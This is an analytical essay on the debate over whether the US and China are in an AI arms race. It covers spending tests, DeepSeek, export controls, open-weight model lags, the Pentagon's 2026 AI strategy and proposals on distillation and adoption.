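# War on the Rocks and the debate over a US–China AI arms race

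## The case against the term "arms race", 2018 to 2021

War on the Rocks is an American website that publishes commentary and podcasts on national security. Ryan Evans, a former think-tank analyst and Defense Department civil servant, founded it in 2013. Most of its contributors are serving or retired military personnel, current or former officials, or academics. They write analysis and opinion, and the site does not break news or publish leaked documents. In 2017 War on the Rocks and the University of Texas launched a journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, which publishes peer-reviewed research and essays by policymakers. The site handed the journal over to the university in February 2025. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), a detailed case against the phrase "AI arms race", appeared in the Review, not on War on the Rocks.

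An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. "AI race" is a looser term for a competition between countries to be first or best in AI, whether for commercial, scientific or military ends, so two countries could be in an AI race without being in an arms race. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen without a surge in spending or hostile intent.

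Some of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) needed to train and run them. Some of it concerns adoption, also called diffusion, which means putting an existing technology into wide and effective use in an economy or an armed force. A country that leads in frontier models can still lag in adoption.

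### Race language before 2021

Opponents of military AI used the phrase as readily as its promoters did. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons and asked whether humanity would start a global AI arms race or prevent one. US officials then used the phrase to argue for doing more. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, then under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". He was calling for more American investment, so the remark was closer to a complaint than a reassurance. In a 2020 article for *Wired*, Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief acquisition officer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

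Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity fellow at the think tank New America, was among the early critics. In Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, he pointed out that the White House technology official Michael Kratsios had also adopted the framing. Sherman thought the term was wrong because the two countries' AI sectors were entangled. Chinese companies had put billions of dollars into American AI firms, and researchers on both sides shared data and wrote papers together. A better system for predicting cancer would help patients in both countries. He feared that winner-takes-all thinking would lead to export controls so broad that they hurt American universities and businesses.

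Some who doubted that the race was between the US and China still used the term. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), forecast that because AI is a general-purpose technology, there would be many arms races among many states and some violent non-state groups, rather than a single race between Washington and Beijing.

War on the Rocks published both sides of the debate in 2019. In June, *Have Strategists Drunk the “AI Race” Kool-Aid?* (Rogers, 2019) complained that the idea of a US–China race for AI dominance had become "something of an axiom". Zac Rogers, a researcher at Flinders University in Australia, accepted that states were competing over chips, cables, data centres and capital. But he objected that strategists who fixed on military uses were ignoring digital technology's effects on their own societies, which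 he considered the real front line. He argued that "winning" means nothing unless a country first decides what it wants AI for, and he wanted governments to slow development down.

Four months later Long (2019), in *From Our Foxhole*, opened with the premise that the race "is on — and China might win". James Long was an Army captain answering a call for ideas from a congressional commission on AI. Most of the article is about a shortage of technical talent, which Long proposed to ease by making junior soldiers product managers on AI projects. He had tried this with a University of Southern California team that ran a forecasting tournament on Korean security. He offered no evidence that the race was under way, and Rogers never tested the claim against military budgets or deployments.

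### Scharre's argument

Scharre did apply a test. He works at CNAS and earlier led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, so he was not writing as an opponent of military AI.

He begins with the technology. AI, he writes, is not a weapon like a missile or a tank. It is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine, with uses across every industry. Countries may well be racing to adopt it, and the stakes could be very high. Scharre points to the industrial revolution: in 1790 Europe had about a quarter of world manufacturing output and China about a third, and by 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China six. Military power followed. On this view the larger prize lies in productivity and growth, with weapons a smaller part of it. (*The Algorithms of August* starts from the same comparison with engines and electricity and still predicts arms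 races, so the comparison cannot settle the matter alone.)

For competition over AI in weapons, Scharre borrows a definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military outlays of two or more nations. The growth must come from the military rivalry, not domestic causes, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and interdependence, but he argues that their spending does not qualify. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the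 US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total of more than $700 billion.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better. He uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's definition, in which what a state does to protect itself often makes other states less secure. Citing another scholar, Charles Glaser, he adds that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack, but the rival's reaction can leave both sides worse off. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides suffered more as a result, and neither gained a great advantage.

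Scharre gives most attention to the danger that militaries will field AI before testing it properly. Machine learning systems fail in new ways, and a 2019 RAND study for Congress found the Pentagon's testing processes "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and performed as intended. His main precedent is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Scharre uses the F-35 fighter to argue that even slow military bureaucracies can rush. It took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

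These cases show that deadlines reduce testing. They are weaker evidence that competition with a foreign rival does so, because the V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre infers, plausibly, that rivalry has the same effect as budget pressure. He had already argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article of April 2019, which CNAS (2019) excerpted, that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

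He therefore recommended that states invest in testing, be open about their test procedures where they can, and explore confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as sharing information to lower the risk of accidental conflict. He also said they should stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because the claim encourages others to take shortcuts. He did not want the United States to hold back from military AI.

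### The spending test in 2026

Scharre's 0.7 percent is a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's test measures growth in total military spending. A tiny budget line can double every year, so an updated comparison has to include both AI's share and the growth of the whole budget.

The share has risen considerably, at least in the budget request. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked for $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure (mostly government-owned computing centres), $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence and $0.5 billion for AI demonstration projects. The trade outlet MeriTalk gives a broader total of $58.5 billion, which includes joint command-and-control systems.

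| Measure | Amount | Share of defence budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research and development, 2020 (cited by Scharre) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Three AI lines, 2027 request | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| AI and joint command and control, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| Three AI lines plus the main drone programme, 2027 request | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the 2020 estimate covers research and development, while most of the 2027 money would buy infrastructure. MeriTalk also describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort. If it were spread evenly over five years, for example, it would come to about 0.6 percent of the 2027 total each year, which is roughly Scharre's starting figure. Even so, Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports no money for this programme in 2025 or 2026, so the request is a real jump.

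Growth in the whole budget at first appears to meet Wallace's test easily. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) puts the requested increase at about 42 percent, which even after inflation is far above his upper figure of 25 percent.

But Congress has not agreed to this request, and most of the AI money is in doubt. All the AI lines in the table's second row are in a $350 billion "mandatory" portion, which depends on a special budget bill outside the yearly defence appropriation. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were already making such a bill less likely. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that by November Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion package is "not going to happen". The Senate's own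 bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion, but the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that it absorbs only about $69 billion of the $350 billion, with priority for missile defence, drones and munitions.

If $1,450 billion is a 42 percent increase, the 2026 budget is about $1,020 billion. The Senate bill would raise that by around 8 percent before inflation, which is below Wallace's 10 percent. The 8 percent figure is rough because the accounts do not match exactly.

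Scharre's conclusion still holds on his own test, though by a much smaller margin than in 2021, and largely because Congress did not approve the full request. Even if it had, calling the result an *AI* arms race would still have been odd, because the Pentagon asked for slightly more for critical minerals ($48.7 billion) than for sovereign AI. Wallace's definition also requires that a rival's spending rise sharply at the same time and because of the rivalry, which American budget documents cannot establish.

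### Racing in speed, and in adoption

A good reply to these arguments is that spending may be the wrong measure. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a military that buys or adapts their models can field new capabilities quickly on a flat budget, and its rival can hurry to match it in the same way. Scharre anticipated part of this reply in 2021, arguing that private spending weakened the case for an "arms" race because little of it went into weapons. That answer is harder to defend now. Chatham House (2026), the British think tank, describes commercial AI firms as increasingly embedded in national security and defence, and says investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide.

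Scharre partly accepts the term when he discusses speed. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than humans, even if they decide badly. Each side might automate more of its operations to keep up, until people could no longer follow the fighting or stop it. Trading algorithms have caused similar "flash crashes" in financial markets, where prices plunge in moments, but a regulator can halt trading and no one can do that in a war. Scharre calls this competition a possible "arms race in speed". He borrows the sense from biologists, who speak of arms races between predators and prey, and admits that it does not fit the traditional definition in security studies. He also notes that some scholars define arms races without any numerical threshold. A reader who prefers those definitions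 could accept all his facts and still use the term, so part of the dispute is over a word, though the risks he describes do not depend on it.

In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and again disputed that there was an arms race in spending. The summary of the interview calls the US–China rivalry an "adoption competition", which depends on which military's organisational culture can put the technology to use. Scharre compared AI with tanks and aeroplanes, and said that working out how to use those mattered more than getting them first or having the best ones. "Adoption competition" is a better description than "arms race" of a contest in which both sides can buy similar tools. It does little to rule out haste, though, because a military that believes it is behind in adoption has the same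 reason to skimp on testing.

### No finish line

In May 2026 two American law professors challenged the idea of a race on different grounds. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that no event would end an AI race the way the Moon landing ended the space race, and that a lead does not last because knowledge leaks. Their best example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

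Like Scharre, they think talk of a race can bring about the security dilemma it is meant to describe, and that it undermines safety. Their central argument, that there is no finish line, counts against the "AI race" that politicians promise to win, but much less against the claim that two militaries are arming in response to each other. Arms races in Wallace's sense never had finish lines either; Britain and Germany could have gone on building battleships indefinitely.

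Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage rests on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. They also consider the strongest challenge to their argument, an AI system good enough to improve itself, which might give its owner a permanent lead. They doubt this would happen, because returns in technology usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the limits, and American labs' competitors may be better placed in both. If they are wrong and the gains compound, the contest could have something like a finish line.

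## DeepSeek and the question of who leads, from January 2025

R1, the DeepSeek model that Arbel and Tokson cite, came out on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Unlike o1, it was open-weight: anyone could download its parameters, run it on their own machines and modify it. Ege Erdil's analysis from that month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

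The low cost caused much of the alarm in Washington. The usual view had been that American firms were well ahead, partly because they could afford enormous compute budgets and the best Nvidia chips, according to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Biden administration had tried to protect that lead with export controls, which limited foreign sales of advanced AI chips and foreign access to them. If a little-known Chinese company could match o1 cheaply and without the best chips, the lead was thinner than people had thought and the controls might not be working. Tech stocks fell sharply. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for the American technology sector (Turkel, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told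 the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

The best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, covered only the final, successful training run of V3, a model DeepSeek had released in December 2024. It left out the hundreds of experiments that came before, so it covered less than many people assumed. Gregory Allen of CSIS explained in testimony to the House science committee that the figure came from multiplying 2,788,000 hours of chip time by an estimated $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

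Training costs were also falling before DeepSeek. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, points out that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which amounts to a 262,000-fold reduction over 12 years. V3 was roughly a GPT-4-level model and came 21 months after GPT-4, so the trend alone would have cut the compute required by a factor of about six. DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but any competent laboratory could have achieved some of the saving by then.

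### The forum of 28 January

Eight days after R1's release, War on the Rocks put the title question of *Is China or the United States Winning the Race in AI Innovation?* (Chilukuri, Beecher and colleagues, 2025) to four people. They were Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS; Zach Beecher, a partner at the investment firm America's Frontier Fund; Melanie Sisson, a defence scholar at the Brookings Institution; and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The question was about commercial AI and what it meant for national security, so it concerned an AI race more than an arms race.

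Chilukuri thought R1 had "humbled" those who believed China was years behind. R1 was comparable to o1 but trailed OpenAI's more advanced o3. He credited R1's performance to large gains in algorithmic efficiency, which he attributed partly to Chinese talent and partly to necessity, since DeepSeek could not freely buy the best chips.

He therefore forecast that China would probably struggle to keep up through better algorithms alone if the United States and its partners enforced export controls better, built more computing infrastructure and protected their intellectual property. He added that models need a lot of compute to run as well as to train, so a country short of good chips might produce an excellent model but be unable to serve it to many users. He expected the shortage to limit AI adoption in China and widen the gap in performance.

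Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the next day, drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to economise. Chilukuri also thought that scarcity had encouraged efficiency, so the disagreement is over how long efficiency can make up for missing hardware. American companies can copy DeepSeek's techniques and apply them on far more chips, which supports Chilukuri's view. Arbel and Tokson's point that a leader's releases show its rivals what works counts against it.

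R1 was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips bought before the United States restricted them in October 2023, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. DeepSeek's founder had called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the idea that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* said controls could at best slow China down, and only if Washington stopped large-scale smuggling and kept the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC from producing a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

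### What became of the controls

Chilukuri's forecast was conditional, and Washington met his conditions unevenly. American companies did build. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

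In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the department now considers licence applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule published in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list remote users based in China or owned by Chinese companies.

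A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap in the controls in November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get round existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Linked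 data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule cannot have affected any model now on the market. So Chilukuri's condition about tighter controls was at best partly met for nearly all the time since the forum.

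### The gap in late 2026

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the two comparisons are similar but not identical.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index and the release of the open model's weights. R1's lag was 130 days, counted from the first release of o1. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

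These lags depend on which dates are used. Willison was already using the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and counting from then would reduce the lag at release to 52 days. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true American lead is longer.

Other measures give larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those whose questions are secret. For cyber capabilities, there are estimates from Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

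| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
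| AISI, 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most here because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A follower trying to build a reputation has good reason to do so. The private figure is roughly double the public one, and is probably the better guide to how the models compare on unfamiliar work.

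The trend is less clear. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release, which fits Chilukuri's forecast. AISI found the opposite in cyber, where the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire took V4, DeepSeek's next major model, as proof that the American lead was holding and the controls were working, since it could not compete with the best US models. But V4 was one company's product, and Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026, was only 95 days behind by Raschka's count.

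I would not call the forecast of a widening gap confirmed. The gap has stayed between three and ten months, depending on the test, despite a very large American advantage in spending. Chinese companies have also had more than algorithmic efficiency to rely on. They could rent chips abroad and train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), and they were under pressure from domestic competition that Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls brutal.

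Chilukuri's point about the compute needed to run models has held up better. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights eased the problem by letting other companies run K3 on their own hardware, which spreads a Chinese model around the world but does not increase the number of chips in China.

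### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding thinks the race to have the best model is mostly the wrong contest. He makes the case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, raise productivity only when many ordinary industries adopt them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one with enough moderately skilled engineers to spread them. His account differs from the common theory that countries rise by dominating new industries and taking the profits of being first.

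His evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, the glamorous science-based industry of the time. The United States still became the leading economy, and Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American mechanical engineers carried from one industry to the next. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan did not, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses computerised more widely and American universities trained far more software engineers.

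Ding applied the idea to China in a 2023 article in the *Review of International Political Economy*. China ranked, on average, about 14th in the world on Global Innovation Index indicators of the capacity to innovate, but about 47th on indicators of the capacity to spread technology. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and compares China with the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led outsiders to overrate its economy. He has also counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher publishing at leading AI venues.

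If Ding is right, R1 was weak evidence about long-run power, as is any lead measured in months. But his figures describe China's general ability to spread technology before the chatbot boom, not its use of AI now, and current surveys do not settle which country is ahead in using AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a 2024 survey in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, although the Americans were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. A 2025 McKinsey survey found that AI use was about equally common in Greater China and North America. Chinese policymakers also seem to share Ding's priorities. According to Brookings' comparison of the two countries' strategies, they care more about efficiency and putting AI to work across the economy than about reaching human-level AI first.

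A larger objection is that electricity spread slowly because factories had to be rebuilt around it, whereas a company can start using a new model within minutes of its release. Companies get the tool sooner, but this does less to speed up the reorganisation that Ding thinks matters, such as retraining staff and changing how work gets done.

### From benchmarks to military power

A three-month lag measures how much later a second model reached the same score, not how many soldiers or firms use either model or what they use it for. A military has to buy the model, connect it to classified data, test it, train people on it and change its procedures. Those steps can easily take years, so two armed forces whose models are three months apart could be a decade apart in how they use them, with either one ahead. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls the American lead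 "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint for similar reasons. Scharre makes much the same point with the phrase "adoption competition".

Cyber operations are the main exception, because the model can do much of the work as soon as someone downloads it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tests, but for a defender with unpatched software, that lag matters less than what the model can do.

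## Race language in Pentagon policy and two articles of June 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put new AI models into use within weeks of their release. The order is part of a six-page memorandum he signed, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

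Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. He wants commanders to ask how they would have designed their procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild them, rather than just add AI to existing work. He began with seven "pace-setting projects", each of which was due to give its first demonstration within six months. One develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.

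The memorandum uses the word "race" five times, once as "arms race" in a paragraph on procurement: "In the AI arms race, system architectures must enable component replacement at commercial velocity". In practice, programme managers must buy modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to replace a part without the original contractor's help. When a better model comes out, the military can then swap it in without rebuilding the rest of the system.

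This order depends less on an arms race for its justification than almost anything else Hegseth asks for. Replaceable parts make a military less dependent on its contractors and make a faulty model easier to remove, so even a military with no rival would want them. The same is true of his orders to catalogue data and hire technical staff.

Hegseth's deadlines and waivers are different. He wants the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set in law, and his list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification, which Scharre feared militaries would rush. Hegseth justifies this by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (He does not define "imperfect alignment", which usually refers to AI that does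 not do what its makers or users intend.) Without a rival close behind, there would be little reason to accept those alignment risks for the sake of speed.

### An assumed race, and the case for urgency

Hegseth assumes that the race exists without arguing for it. Singh, in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that he treats it as "the weather", a settled condition in which officials make their decisions. The unclassified memorandum supports this reading, since it does not name China or describe what any adversary spends or fields. It states that the United States already leads, which is a strange reason for taking more risks. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said more bluntly that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*.

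Few people expect a directive to subordinates to argue for its premises, and this one has a classified annex that may contain evidence about China, but the public has only the assertion. In a Brookings discussion, David Edelman called American race talk something of "a rationalization of policy", produced after the fact, although he thought a race did drive politics and economics in China.

The best defence of urgency doesn't require an arms race in Wallace's sense. Like Arbel and Tokson's argument, it starts from the fact that knowledge leaks. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that if nobody can hoard the ideas behind AI, the advantage goes to whoever has the chips, talent and organisation to use them soonest. The foreign policy think tank FPRI (2026) sees China's own military AI effort as this kind of contest.

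This is a strong argument for learning quickly by giving troops the tools and fixing what goes wrong, but a much weaker one for waiving tests, because a military gains little by being first to field something that fails. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* also favours faster adoption, but calls the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

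### Lin on China's domestic competition

David Lin says much more about China than Hegseth does. Lin is a former CIA analyst who now advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition. In his War on the Rocks article of 4 June, he argues that Washington has spent nearly a decade responding to China's 2017 AI plan as though it described what Chinese companies do. He thinks market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has.

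Chinese commentators call the country's domestic AI competition *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning that it is so fierce it wears down everyone in it. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent price cut for its V4-Pro. Companies offer millions to poach each other's researchers. More than 30 provincial governments back rival firms, and Anhui province's AI plan justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions, not national security.

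Beijing can still step in when it wants to. After Jack Ma criticised regulators, Beijing cancelled the $37 billion flotation of his company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. In April 2026 it ordered the reversal of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. DeepSeek at first avoided all outside capital, but by June it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. Lin thinks Beijing lets the companies compete and then draws the winners closer, which he considers more improvisation than strategy.

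This point has limits. Lawfare points out that a model must be registered with the state to operate legally in China, so every company on the market has met official content and security standards. Registration lets Beijing block a product but does not give it control of the research behind it. The Chinese military can also use a model developed through commercial competition as easily as one developed under a five-year plan.

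Lin's evidence bears on the term "arms race", though he doesn't make the connection himself. Wallace excluded growth with domestic causes from his definition. If ByteDance cuts its prices because of Alibaba, Washington's decisions about its own military AI will have little effect on those cuts. That fits poorly with Hegseth's picture of adversaries on a wartime footing, and it also weakens the hope that calmer American language would slow Chinese companies down.

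Although Lin calls export controls "a depreciating asset", he would still keep them on the best chips, because compute is "China's genuine weakness", and enforce them better with allies. He also wants public-private partnerships to produce Western open-weight models, along with affordable hardware to run them. He cites figures showing that Chinese open-weight models had reached 17.1 percent of global model downloads, against 15.9 percent for American ones. His other figure, that roughly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, looks high beside this, though the two measure different things. Both proposals assume a contest, since the first is meant to slow China and the second to win users from it.

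The rest of his advice does not depend on a race. He would base blacklists and investment screening on a company's ties to the state, such as its share of revenue from government contracts and its staff's posts in state institutes, instead of treating every Chinese firm alike. Any country could do this to avoid equipping a potential enemy's army. He also recommends security standards for open-weight models and steady funding for basic research, which would make sense even without a rival.

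By Lin's own account, the chip shortage helped push Chinese companies into smuggling, open-weight releases and copying American models, so the controls he wants to keep have contributed to some of the behaviour he wants to stop.

### Elbaum on distillation

The next day, War on the Rocks published *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026), an article about copying AI models. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that the Pentagon's advantage rests on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that anyone with a subscription can learn from those models.

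In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and records the answers, including any reasoning it displays. The developer then trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. The teacher's owner has already paid for the expensive part, finding out by trial and error how to get good answers. The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights or code, so controls on hardware do little to prevent distillation.

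To show how much distillation saves, Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The Stanford team started from Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model, though Elbaum describes Llama as the teacher. The $600 therefore excludes the cost of building Llama. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a capable model after someone has paid to build it.

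Elbaum's argument about time does not depend on that example. The Pentagon runs its copies of frontier models on classified networks, where rivals cannot query them, but the companies sell the same models, or closely related ones, to the public. A rival can begin collecting a model's answers within days of its release. The military has to connect the model to its data and systems, and Elbaum fears the rival will have its copy before that work is done.

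Elbaum admits that it is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send millions of queries to its Claude models. The White House has complained of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In July, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. These accounts suggest that distillation is happening and has reached military research. Elbaum infers its share of China's catch-up by elimination. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China has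 15 percent, so he argues that something must be making up the difference. Better algorithms and rented or smuggled chips could also explain a good part of it.

Elbaum's main remedy is to delay the public release of some AI models so that the military gets them first. The Pentagon would place liaisons inside AI companies to learn, months before release, what new models can do. If they saw a large enough advance, the National Security Council could issue a "strategic overmatch" designation, which would trigger the delay. An "overmatch premium" would compensate the company for lost sales. He cites an executive order that already provides for voluntary federal access up to 30 days before release, but he wants a longer delay.

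This proposal makes sense only if there is a race, and it could make one worse. A military that takes exclusive possession of the newest models gives its rival good reason to assume the worst about how it uses them, which is how a security dilemma starts. The proposal would also delay access for everyone else who could use the models, including hospitals and companies defending their networks.

His other proposals are about using models well. He wants the Pentagon to tune them on fresh data from the places where its forces operate, and to treat integration as a problem of whole workflows. He also wants automated "safety floors", tests that stop an update from breaking something the previous version could do. A military with no competitor would need these tests just as much. Elbaum says the department is moving faster than its oversight can sustain.

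The two June articles conflict on one point. Lin wants the United States to publish more open-weight models, while Elbaum wants to keep the best models' outputs away from rivals for longer. Washington could do both by publishing models good enough for most businesses and holding back the best ones. But the better the published models are at winning users from Qwen and DeepSeek, the more Chinese laboratories will learn from them.

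### Adoption and testing

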